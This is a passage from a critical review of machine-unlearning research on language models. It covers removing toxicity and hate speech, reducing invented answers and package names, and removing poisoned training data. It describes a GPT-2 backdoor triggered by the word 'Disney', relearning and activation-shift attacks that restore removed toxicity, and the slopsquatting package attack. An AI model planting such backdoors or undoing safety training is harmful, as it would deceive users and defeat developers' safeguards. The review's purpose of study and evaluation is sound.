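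Several other judges are in use. Atil and colleagues used a classifier built on BERT, an older and smaller language model, and trained it on their own human-labelled texts. They report that it handles unfamiliar material better than the alternatives. In the SKU experiments, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of labelled examples and asked it to judge each answer. Judges differ in what they count as harmful. Liu and colleagues, for instance, told GPT-4 to count a random answer as harmful if it contained sensitive words.

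### Why a lower score need not mean less abuse

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, and it can learn their mistakes. If the raters mistake a friendly phrase in an unfamiliar dialect for an insult, the classifier will tend to do the same. The names of minority groups can cause a similar error. If "gay" occurs mostly in abusive comments in the training data, the classifier may treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity and give "My brother is gay" a higher toxicity score than "My brother is a dentist".

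Such errors can make unlearning look successful when no abuse has gone. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless text in standard English and 15 per cent in some other dialect, and that a model writes a fifth of its answers in that dialect. Even if none of the answers is abusive, the classifier flags

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 15 = 7 \ \text{per cent}.$$

If unlearning only stops the model from writing in the dialect, the figure drops to 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but some of the real improvements below are two points or less.

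### Harmful answers fall to 1 per cent

Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, together with the penalty that protects normal answers. The share of harmful outputs fell from 47 to 1 per cent on prompts from the forget set, and from 53 to 3 per cent on prompts the model had not seen during unlearning. On Llama 2 7B, it fell from 54 to 2 per cent on prompts from the forget set, and from 51.5 to 1 per cent on unseen prompts. Each figure is based on 200 prompts. The table gives the results for OPT-1.3B, where diversity is the share of distinct tokens in a text.

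| Treatment of OPT-1.3B | Harmful, forget-set prompts | Harmful, unseen prompts | Diversity, forget-set prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% | 0.787 |
| Fine-tuning on books | 34.5% | 34.5% | 0.582 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 4% | 7.5% | 0.868 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.118 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 6% | 7% | 0.832 |
| Gradient ascent with a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.864 |

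The diversity of 0.118 shows that the model mostly printed blanks, and a blank passes any test for harmful content. The model did learn something general, because it also printed blanks in response to unseen harmful questions, while its answers to ordinary factual questions stayed about as good as before, as estimated by a separate scoring model. But the unseen questions came from the same collection as the forget set, so the model may have learned suppression, that is, to recognise that kind of question and stop writing.

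Diversity scores don't reliably show whether a model's answers are meaningful, so someone has to read them. A model that gives the same refusal to every question scores 0.864, presumably because few words repeat within the sentence. A string of unrelated characters can also score very high. On Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent raised diversity from 0.355 to 0.953, although Yao and colleagues describe the outputs of their unlearned models as mostly blanks or nonsense.

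The share of harmful outputs can also fall without unlearning. Fine-tuning OPT-2.7B on books cut it from 52.5 to 15 per cent, probably because the model had started to write in the style of a novel instead of answering. The quality score of its normal answers also fell, from −3.6 to −5.4. The same fine-tuning hardly changed Llama 2 7B, but without this comparison, researchers may attribute to unlearning a reduction that other fine-tuning would also have produced.

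Yao and colleagues conclude that unlearning took less computing time than reinforcement learning from human feedback and gave better results. The evidence for better results is weak, since 1 per cent of 200 prompts is two harmful answers and 4 per cent is eight. The model trained on human feedback also still wrote varied answers, so gradient ascent did better only if a blank counts as a good answer.

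The judge that Yao and colleagues used was trained on the same collection of questions and answers that the forget set came from, which they see as a reason to trust its accuracy. Arora, Gundavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a small scale with a classifier trained on toxic comments. The share of responses judged toxic fell from 32 to 8 per cent for OPT-1.3B and from 41 to 11 per cent for OPT-2.7B. The improvement is still large under this second judge, but the remaining 8 per cent is higher than the 1 per cent that Yao and colleagues reported.

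Liu and colleagues also repeated gradient ascent, on models up to Llama 2 13B and with GPT-4 as the judge. The share of the 13B model's answers that were harmful fell from 55.5 to 1 per cent, but the perplexity of its answers to normal prompts rose from 19.5 to more than 1,000. The version with random answers had the same problem. These results contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that normal answers survive. Both findings may be right, because the method is so sensitive to its settings, but a developer should not count on the better outcome.

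These results do not measure hate speech. The forget set consists of many kinds of harmful questions and answers, including requests for help with crimes, so a model could reach a very low harmful share and still insult immigrants when asked to continue a story.

### REPO: making toxic and harmless text look alike inside the model

Sepahvand and colleagues designed representation erasure-based preference optimisation (REPO), which appeared in February 2026, to change what the model computes as well as how likely it is to write an insult. The method starts from 24,576 pairs of texts, with both texts in a pair continuing the same opening from Wikipedia. The model writes one continuation normally. For the other, the researchers steer it towards abuse with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden activations. Because the two continuations share an opening, they differ less in subject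 than unrelated texts would.

A second small network, the discriminator, then reads the activations at the model's last layer, one token at a time. For each token $t$ it estimates the probability $q_t$ that the token belongs to a toxic continuation. Its loss on a text $s$ is

$$L_{\mathrm{dom}} = -\frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{t} \big[ d \log q_t + (1 - d) \log (1 - q_t) \big],$$

where $d$ is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one. If the discriminator gives the right answer with 95 per cent confidence, the loss per token is 0.05. If it can only guess, $q_t$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

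The discriminator learns to reduce this loss, which makes it better at spotting toxic tokens, while the language model learns to increase the loss, which makes those tokens harder to spot. Gradient reversal lets both happen in one training step. It passes the activations to the discriminator unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 before the gradient reaches the language model.

Left to itself, the model could win by making all its activations identical, which would destroy it. An anchor prevents this. On the harmless continuations, a penalty $L_{\mathrm{retain}}$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original, using the KL divergence. The language model minimises

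$$\alpha L_{\mathrm{retain}} - (1 - \alpha) L_{\mathrm{dom}},$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.2 for GPT-2 and 0.5 for Gemma 2B. The harmless side stays in place, so the toxic side has to move towards it.

REPO makes it hard for a small network, the discriminator, to tell the model's activations on toxic text from those on polite text. This should change what the model writes because the final activations determine the next token. If the activations after half an insult are the same as those after half a polite sentence, the model will continue both in the same way. REPO only approximates this, since activations that one small network struggles to tell apart may still differ. On GPT-2 Small, the average toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.51 to 0.24 with a one-layer discriminator and to 0.19 with a stronger, two-layer one. The one-layer discriminator evidently missed some signs of toxicity,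 and the two-layer one may miss others.

On the paired data, REPO reduced GPT-2 Small's toxicity score from 0.28 to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO, 0.151 for DPO and 0.153 for RMU. A table in the same paper gives 0.102 for REPO, which does not change the ranking. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 28.0 to 28.2. For Gemma 2B, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 41.8 per cent before REPO and 42.2 per cent after. REPO thus avoids the blank outputs that made the early results hard to interpret.

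Sepahvand and colleagues then ran a relearning test, in which they tried to bring the toxicity back by fine-tuning the unlearned models on ten toxic examples. The table shows the average scores on RealToxicityPrompts and the share of the original reduction that this fine-tuning undid.

| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | Reduction undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 29% |
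| GPT-2 Medium, NPO | 0.513 | 0.230 | 0.377 | 52% |
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 46% |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 15% |
| Gemma 2B, NPO | 0.486 | 0.439 | 0.461 | 47% |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 25% |

REPO resisted relearning best, but ten examples still restored more than a quarter of the toxicity it had removed from GPT-2 Medium. Its advantage was also smaller on the paired data, where relearning raised GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score by 0.053 after REPO, 0.056 after DPO and 0.059 after NPO. REPO's final score on that data was the lowest mainly because its score before relearning was lower. Further training on harmless text restored almost no toxicity after any of the three methods.

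The NPO results for Gemma are a poor baseline. On the paired data, the model had a higher toxicity score after NPO (0.247) than the original model (0.208). NPO may have been run with unsuitable settings.

Two other attacks gave mixed results. Prompts optimised to defeat unlearning raised GPT-2 Medium's score from 0.224 to 0.660 after DPO, but only from 0.206 to 0.208 after REPO. The second attack, which requires no training, cancels the average shift that unlearning caused in the activations. It raised GPT-2 Medium's score to 0.308 after REPO and 0.315 after DPO, but had almost no effect on Gemma after REPO.

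According to the paper, REPO erases toxicity while other methods only mask it. That claim is too strong for GPT-2 Medium, where a third of the reduction could be reversed without retraining. The paper also does not report the most direct check, training a new probe on the finished model. An appendix finds that the parameters most closely tied to toxicity kept almost the same direction, while the activations they produce changed considerably. This resembles preference training, which leaves much of the mechanism behind toxic output in place. REPO seems to remove more toxicity than the other methods do, but how much more is uncertain.

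The largest model in these experiments was Gemma 2B, and none of the models had been further trained as a chatbot. Sepahvand and colleagues chose small models so that they could examine every layer, and they expect the method to scale. They evaluated the results only with Perspective and used no human raters.

### Why an objective for facts works badly on abuse

In May 2026, Atil and colleagues asked whether one kind of unlearning objective can work for both dangerous knowledge and toxicity. On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, an objective designed for toxicity reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 per cent, while the RMU-like objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced it by 2 to 3 per cent. Atil and colleagues do not specify whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original toxicity.

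They attribute the difference to where the model stores facts and abuse. To complete a sentence about the capital of France, the model has to connect a particular subject with a particular answer. Earlier research traces this connection to fairly stable places. Information about the subject is strongest at the subject's own tokens in the early layers, and the last token of the text becomes important in the middle and late layers. Abuse has no such subject because it is a way of writing about anything, and its signals are spread over many dimensions and layers.

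To find these signals, Atil and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of several layers, using texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Each probe gives a direction $w^i$ that best separates the activations of the two kinds of text at layer $i$. In Llama 3.1 8B, most pairs of directions from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so they were more than 60 degrees apart. At 60 degrees, erasing one direction would leave 87 per cent of the other's length. Editing a single layer's direction can therefore miss most of the signal in another layer.

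Their forget term acts on nine layers at once, three early, three middle and three late:

$$L_F = \mathbb{E} \sum_{i} \big( M^i(x) \cdot w^i \big)^2,$$

where $M^i(x)$ is the activation at layer $i$ for the last token of a toxic text $x$. The term is zero when the activation is perpendicular to the toxicity direction. In two dimensions, with the activation $(3, 4)$ and the direction $(1, 0)$, it equals 9, and training pushes the activation towards $(0, 4)$. Unlike RMU's random target, this leaves the rest of the activation alone. Changing only one or two layers of Llama had little effect on toxicity, while groups of three or more usually did better.

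Atil and colleagues combine toxicity and general ability into one score by multiplying 1 minus the toxicity rate by rescaled accuracy on MMLU. The rescaling sets guessing to 0 and answering every question correctly to 1. A model that is never toxic but has lost all its knowledge therefore scores 0.

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Layer-specific directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
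| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

By this measure, neither version of RMU improved on the unmodified model. The new method improved all four models, but only Llama by much. The gains of 0.02 for Mistral and Qwen might disappear with a different random seed or classifier. The gains are small partly because lost knowledge offsets some of the benefit of lower toxicity. For example, if toxicity fell from 40 to 30 per cent while accuracy on MMLU fell from 60 to 57 per cent, the combined score would rise only from 0.28 to 0.30.

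The training also did not always reach its target. In Qwen, the forget term rose above 80 at some late layers, so the activations there still pointed strongly along the toxicity direction. Even where the term falls, the model might carry the same information along a different direction, because the toxicity directions come from the original model and stay fixed. REPO's discriminator could adapt to such a change because it keeps learning as the model changes. Atil and colleagues found less toxic output, but they did not run a relearning test, so it is unclear whether the model could easily return to its old behaviour.

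### Hate speech aimed at groups

General toxicity and hate speech overlap, but a test for one can miss the other. "Your code is garbage, you idiot" is toxic but doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a group. A polite paragraph on why Muslims make bad neighbours is hate speech even if it contains no rude words.

Only one of the unlearning studies discussed here tests hate speech separately. *Split, Unlearn, Merge* (Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 groups that concentrates on implicit hate. Its method, Spunge, splits the toxic examples by target, unlearns each part in a separate copy of the model, and then merges the copies. The five targets were Mexicans, women, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people with physical disabilities. For each parameter, merging discards the smallest changes, determines whether the copies on balance raised or lowered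 it, and averages the changes in that direction. If the changes to one parameter are 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, −0.02 and 0, the merged change is 0.04.

Task-vector negation without splitting reduced Zephyr 7B's share of toxic completions from 20.48 to 5.65 per cent, and splitting reduced it further to 3.88. For Llama 2 7B, the share fell from 15.95 to 4.26 per cent without splitting and to 2.96 with it. Most of the improvement came from negation alone, and splitting added one or two percentage points. Average accuracy on ten academic benchmarks changed by less than one point in either model. IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content*, which describes work by a team that includes one of the paper's co-authors, reports a drop from 15.4 to 4.8 per cent for a Llama model.

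The effect probably extended beyond the five groups. If the test prompts were spread evenly over all 13 groups, and unlearning had removed every toxic completion about those five and none about the others, Zephyr's rate would still have been 12.6 per cent. A wider effect is encouraging for developers who cannot collect hateful examples about every group. Some groups may still have benefited little despite a lower average, so Kadhe and colleagues are right to compare the groups one by one as well.

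RMU also did better here than Atil and colleagues' work suggests. Without splitting, it lowered Zephyr's rate from 20.48 to 14.61 per cent. Kadhe and colleagues could not find settings that worked on Llama 2 7B, so tuning may explain part of the disagreement. ToxiGen's statements also name particular groups, which may give RMU something closer to a subject to target.

The forget set, the test prompts and the judge's training data all come from ToxiGen, which is the main weakness of this evidence. A model could learn to avoid ToxiGen's style of statement and still write hateful posts in the style of a forum or a political speech, and the judge might miss them. The experiment does not include a relearning test. The models were given texts to continue, so the results do not show how a chatbot would respond to somebody who asks it to justify a prejudice.

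### What detoxification may damage

Researchers usually check a detoxified model by measuring its perplexity on Wikipedia text and testing its general knowledge. These checks would reveal a broken model, but they cannot show whether it has become worse at handling minority dialects or at discussing or detecting hate speech. The studies by Sepahvand, Atil and their colleagues report no tests of these abilities, so concerns about them are inferred from how the methods work.

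Damage to a model's handling of a dialect could easily go unnoticed. If one token in 50 of a test text were in the dialect, and perplexity on those tokens doubled, overall perplexity would rise by only 1.4 per cent, say from 28.0 to 28.4. Wikipedia probably contains even less dialect. Atil and colleagues used toxic comments as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, so nothing in the retain set protects casual speech during unlearning. Their probes limit the damage by targeting what separates toxic from harmless text, but if the labellers misread a dialect, the probe's direction will include some of the dialect's features.

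Unlearning may also stop a model from discussing hate speech. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, the model gave blank outputs to questions that deserved no answer, and the normal questions were plainly harmless. A question such as why fascist slogans appealed to young men lies between the two, and the experiments do not show whether the model would answer it. Every example in Spunge's forget set pairs a group with an attack, so task-vector negation may instead make the model less likely to mention the group at all, which would improve its toxicity score.

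Of the possible side effects, a weaker ability to detect toxic text is the one most closely tied to REPO's objective. A model that moderates posts has to tell abusive text from harmless text, and REPO trains the last layer so that a discriminator cannot. The damage may be limited, because the earlier layers change much less and the model can still use them when it classifies a post, and because the training texts were continuations of Wikipedia sentences rather than posts it was asked to judge. A developer could easily check by having the model classify the same labelled posts before and after unlearning, including some in minority dialects and some that quote slurs to condemn them.

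## Results on invented answers

A model can state falsehoods that nobody put in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It was probably guessing, and its training documents are unlikely to have given any of those dates as his birthday.

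### Why models guess when no document is false

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained only on true text would still invent answers. No pattern connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model has to read the date to learn it. But people who write about someone's birthday usually give a date, so a model that imitates their text will give one even when it hasn't learned the right one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

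They estimate how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species seen only once, about a fifth of the next sightings will probably be of species not yet in the notebook. In the same way, the share of facts that occur once in the training data indicates how often users will ask about facts that do not occur at all. For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99 per cent probability

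$$\mathrm{err} \geq \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the model's error rate, $\mathrm{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that state a fact found in no other example, and $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. If a fifth of 100 million training examples each state a birthday found in no other example, and $\delta = 0$, the model gets at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong.

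Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with badly calibrated probabilities could reduce its loss by rescaling them. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large because its output would be nothing like its training text. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable after further training. The later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also distinguishes one-off details from recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not lead to unavoidable errors.

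When a model invents an answer, there is no training data to put in the forget set. Deleting the only document that gives someone's true birthday would leave the model with one more date to guess, so a developer can only try to change the model's tendency to guess.

### Wrong answers become blanks

Yao and colleagues tried to reduce invented answers by having a model unlearn examples of wrong answers. They took the forget set from HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, and the retain set from TruthfulQA. They used 70 per cent of the HaluEval pairs for unlearning and kept 20 per cent for testing.

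They compared each answer with the recorded wrong answer and the correct one using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. An answer counted as a hallucination if its similarity to the wrong answer was 10 per cent higher than its similarity to the correct one. The table shows hallucination rates before and after gradient ascent with the penalty that protects normal answers.

| Model | Hallucinations, forget-set questions | Hallucinations, unseen questions | Diversity, unseen questions |
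|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 58.5% → 11% | 60% → 9% | 0.836 → 0.012 |
| OPT-2.7B | 60% → 10.5% | 55% → 9% | 0.838 → 0.014 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.5% → 13% | 45.5% → 8.5% | 0.473 → 0.012 |

The rates of invented answers fell sharply, even on unseen questions, but the outputs also became less diverse because the unlearned models mostly repeated a single character. Adding random answers to the training did not help, since the outputs were just as empty and the rates ended between 8.5 and 15 per cent.

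Yao and colleagues take the remaining 10 per cent or so as a sign that hallucinations are harder to unlearn than harmful answers. It may instead be an artefact of the judge. A row of identical characters contains no false claim, but BERTScore still gives it some similarity to both reference answers, and the two scores may differ by more than 10 per cent by chance. The judge can also miss errors. If the model names a third person who is neither the right answer nor the recorded wrong one, both similarities may be about equal, and the judge then passes the answer.

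Fine-tuning the two OPT models on books lowered their rates of invented answers by 10 to 14 percentage points. It also lowered their rates of harmful answers, so both measures seem to respond to changes in style.

### Recognising a question is not knowing the answer

Unlearning a wrong answer about one tennis player should not change the model's answer about another. The result on unseen questions therefore probably comes from a shortcut that Yao and colleagues acknowledge, in which the model learns only to distinguish HaluEval's misleading questions from TruthfulQA's supposedly straightforward ones.

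Yao and colleagues' description of TruthfulQA is doubtful. Its creators built it to measure how models mimic human falsehoods, and some of its questions are deliberately misleading. One that Yao and colleagues print asks for the surname of an American businessman who is connected to the Rockefellers and whose first name is "Elon". Since both collections contain misleading questions, the model probably tells the collections apart by something else, such as the wording or length of the questions.

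The retain set causes another problem, because the penalty keeps the model's answers to TruthfulQA close to the original model's, including any false ones. Yao and colleagues scored these answers for general quality and for similarity to the original model's, but did not report how many were true.

The experiment shows that unlearning on about 1,000 small batches of wrong answers can stop a model from answering a recognisable type of question, but not that the model became more truthful. A more truthful model would still answer the questions it could answer correctly and decline the rest. Before unlearning, more than half of Llama 2 7B's answers to unseen HaluEval questions did not count as hallucinations. Some of them were presumably correct, and unlearning replaced those with blanks too.

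Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), whose paper has the same title as the one by Arora and colleagues, tried to get neutral replies such as "I don't know" instead of blanks. They acknowledge that every HaluEval question has a correct answer, but consider collecting such answers too laborious for general use. On an automatic score where higher is better, OPT-1.3B improved from −2.88 to −0.12 and ChatGLM2, another open model, from −1.70 to −0.13. Diversity stayed at 0.89 or above, so the outputs were not blank.

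In one of the paper's examples, the original answer is that the tennis player Henri Leconte won 11 Grand Slam titles, and the answer after unlearning is that there is not enough information to answer. This is better than a false number, but the score is an average, and the paper does not give separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. A model that replied "I don't know" to every HaluEval question might score just as well. Fine-tuning on the correct answers gave a similar score for OPT-1.3B (−0.21) and a better one for ChatGLM2 (0.62), so unlearning has no clear advantage in quality where correct answers exist.

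### Invented software packages

The best results so far concern a much narrower kind of hallucination, in which a model that writes code recommends a package that does not exist. Packages are ready-made code that programmers install by name from public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. If an attacker registers the invented name and puts malicious code there, people who follow the recommendation will install it, and so may an AI agent that installs packages by itself. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

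Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to unlearn such names in two versions of DeepSeek-Coder, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Nobody can list in advance all the names a model will invent, so their method, adaptive unlearning, collects the forget set during training:

1. The model writes code for 20 programming tasks and lists the packages that the code requires.
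2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely. It goes over the same answers several times before the model writes new ones.
4. Once a task stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords the task and training continues with the new wording.

The training loss has three parts,

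$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{CE}}^{\mathrm{real}} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{NPO}}^{\mathrm{invented}} + \lambda_3 L_{\mathrm{CE}}^{\mathrm{other}},$$

with weights of 1, 1.25 and 1. $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $L_{\mathrm{NPO}}$ the loss from negative preference optimisation. Every token belongs to only one part, so the model never gets opposite instructions about the same token. An earlier version ignored all tokens outside package names, and the model's coding ability deteriorated badly.

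For a task about web frameworks, the probabilities of the invented packages "wsgi" and "asgi" fell towards zero during training, while those of two real packages, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", rose to near certainty. The model thus learned what to write instead, which it would not learn from Yao and colleagues' method. With the 7-billion-parameter model, 12.06 per cent of package names were still invented when training only promoted real names, and 12.42 per cent when it only suppressed invented ones. Doing both reduced the share to 2.56 per cent.

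The table compares the full method with two simpler ones. The coding score is the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across four programming benchmarks.

| Treatment | 7B, invented names | 7B, coding score | 16B, invented names | 16B, coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% | 66.98 | 27.75% | 77.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 66.95 | 13.75% | 77.35 |
| NPO | 14.17% | 66.07 | 17.58% | 76.17 |
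| Adaptive unlearning | 2.56% | 68.57 | 6.13% | 73.17 |

Adaptive unlearning reduced the rate of invented names by 88 per cent on the smaller model and 78 per cent on the larger one. The smaller model's average coding score rose slightly, although its score on one of the four benchmarks fell. The larger model's average fell by more than four points. Gradient ascent halved the larger model's rate of invented names while barely lowering its coding score, so adaptive unlearning is not clearly the better choice for that model.

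Spracklen and colleagues are only partly right to call the change surgical. In the smaller model, the KL divergence from the original was 0.08 for code and 1.42 for questions about packages, as intended, but it was also 0.99 for general instructions. They do not report whether its answers to those instructions became worse.

The 40 test prompts are close to the training tasks because ChatGPT wrote them by rewording each of the original 20 twice. The results therefore show that unlearning still works when prompts are reworded, which the method trains for, but not what happens when a user asks for an unfamiliar kind of program.

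The model could in principle replace old invented names with new ones. Any name missing from the saved list counts as invented, so the final rates include new inventions, which must be fairly rare on these tasks, but Spracklen and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining names are new. The rate can also fall without the model inventing fewer names, because it is a share of all the names the model gives. Two invented names out of ten make 20 per cent, but the same two make only 10 per cent if the model adds ten well-known real packages to its answer. A count of invented names per task would avoid this problem.

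### Why a list of real packages makes this easier

A program can check whether any package name exists, so the model can produce unlimited training examples that need no human labels. There is no complete list of general facts, so a similar check could flag a true statement as false because the list lacks it. This could happen even with the large medical database that Alber and colleagues used to check answers.

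Package names are also easy to isolate in a text. If a model writes that Napoleon died on Elba in 1815, which tokens training should suppress is unclear. "Elba" and "1815" are both correct in other sentences about Napoleon, and suppressing them could make the model worse at producing those sentences. Spracklen and colleagues exclude open-ended factual claims because there is no automatic way to check them, and say that their approach suits domains such as bibliographies and formal proofs.

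The lookup checks only whether a package exists, so if the model recommends a real package that is useless for the task, training makes that recommendation more likely. A similar check on legal citations would catch an invented court case but not a real one that decided something else. If an attacker has already registered an invented package name, the lookup will also count it as real, and training will make the model more likely to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the saved copy of the package list for such registrations.

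### What a sound test would count

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it declines when unsure or because it hardly answers anything. A test can distinguish these cases only if it counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, which most benchmarks don't do. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right is a better strategy than abstaining.

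They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The table applies this to three imaginary models that each get 100 questions.

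| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score at $t = 0.5$ | Score at $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −400 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Often declines when unsure | 45 | 10 | 45 | 35 | −45 |

Ranking models by accuracy alone favours one that always answers, while ranking them by hallucination rate alone favours one that never does. With the penalty, the more careful model ranks first at $t = 0.5$, but the one that never answers ranks first at $t = 0.9$. The higher setting may suit questions about drug doses but be far too strict for a pub quiz. Researchers should therefore publish the three counts so that readers can apply a penalty that suits their use.

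The test questions should also differ from the training questions in source, subject and style. Misleading questions that the original model answered correctly and plain ones that it got wrong would be especially useful. A model that has only learned to recognise a style would stop answering the misleading questions and keep inventing answers to the plain ones. None of the three unlearning experiments on invented answers included such a test.

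Training a model to decline when it is unsure may well be feasible. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activations carry information about whether its answers are accurate, and that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. A developer could use such signals to choose which questions to train the model to answer with "I don't know". This would be ordinary fine-tuning towards a better answer and would not require a forget set.

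## Results on poisoned training data

Unlike invented answers, poisoned training data gives a developer specific examples for the model to forget. It is still a stricter test of unlearning than a deletion request, because the harm is a behaviour the model learned from those examples. A planted article about a drug, for example, can lead the model to recommend a wrong dose without quoting the article, so stopping the model from reproducing the text does not show that it will stop recommending that dose.

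In some attacks, the poison hardly resembles the harm it causes. In Witches' Brew, the poison consists of slightly altered pictures, and the error appears on a picture that was never in the training data. After unlearning, a classifier could do badly on every poisoned picture and still make that error.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, argue that accuracy on the forget set is a poor measure because a retrained model may do well or badly on it, depending on which examples were removed. They instead measured the effect of the attack before and after unlearning.

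### Eight methods against four kinds of poison

Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, and they revised it in January 2026. Each method received all the poison as its forget set, so undiscovered poison can't explain a failure. They used four kinds of attack:

- A targeted attack makes an image classifier mislabel one chosen picture.
- A backdoor makes a language model misjudge film reviews that contain the word "Disney".
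- An indiscriminate attack lowers an image classifier's accuracy on everything.
- Gaussian poisoning adds random noise to some training examples. It does no noticeable harm, but it leaves a trace in the model that can be measured.

The image model was ResNet-18, a standard classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The language model was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 25,000 IMDb film reviews to tell positive from negative ones. The backdoor came from 355 of those reviews, or 1.4 per cent.

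Four of the eight methods are gradient ascent, SCRUB, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) and NegGrad+, which combines ascent on the poison with ordinary training on the other data. The remaining four never train on the poison. One continues training on the clean data, and another does the same with random noise added to each step. The last two change only the final layers, one by continuing to train them and the other by retraining them from scratch.

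Each unlearning method could use at most 10 per cent of the computation used for the original training or fine-tuning. GPT-2 was trained on the task for ten passes through the data, so unlearning the poison was limited to one pass. Pawelczyk and colleagues consider this limit generous, because a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money.

### Measuring a trace that does no harm

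The Gaussian test relies on a simple fact about random noise. Let $\xi_z$ be the noise added to example $z$, with standard deviation $\varepsilon_p$ in each coordinate, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean version of that input. The test computes

$$I_z = \frac{\langle g_z, \xi_z \rangle}{\varepsilon_p \lVert g_z \rVert}.$$

If the model was never trained on the noise, $g_z$ does not depend on $\xi_z$. With $g_z$ held fixed, their inner product has mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon_p \lVert g_z \rVert$, so $I_z$ follows the standard normal distribution. If the model was trained on the noise, the average of $I_z$ moves away from 0. Noise cannot be added to words directly, so for text it was added to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

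In one run on ResNet-18 with 750 poisoned images, the average was 0.346 from zero before unlearning and 0.234 after noisy training, so about two thirds of the trace remained. The trace is very faint in a single image. An auditor who accepts one false alarm in a hundred would recognise 2.4 per cent of the poisoned images before unlearning and 1.8 per cent after, compared with 1 per cent if the trace had gone. But the remaining trace is clear in the average over all 750 images, because 0.234 is more than six times the standard error of about 0.037.

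The usual check is a membership inference test, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Most of the eight methods did well on this test, but none fully passed the Gaussian test. An auditor who relied on membership inference would have approved models that the poison still influenced. However, a developer who only wants to stop harmful answers may not care about a harmless trace, so the results for the other attacks matter more in practice.

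### No method removed every kind of poison

Continued training on clean data repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate poisoning but typically failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 1,250 of the 50,000 training images carried indiscriminate poison. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10 per cent.

| Treatment, ten passes through the data | Test accuracy |
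|---|---|
| None | 69.62% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.24% |
| Continued training | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 84.15% |
| Continued training of the last layers | 63.80% |
| Retraining of the last layers | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10% |

Changing only the last layers made the model worse, probably because the earlier layers still computed features that the poison had distorted. The paper says that SCRUB "completely fails" against this attack, but according to its own table, SCRUB recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. The title is also more negative than the results justify, because plain continued training came within three points of a retrained model.

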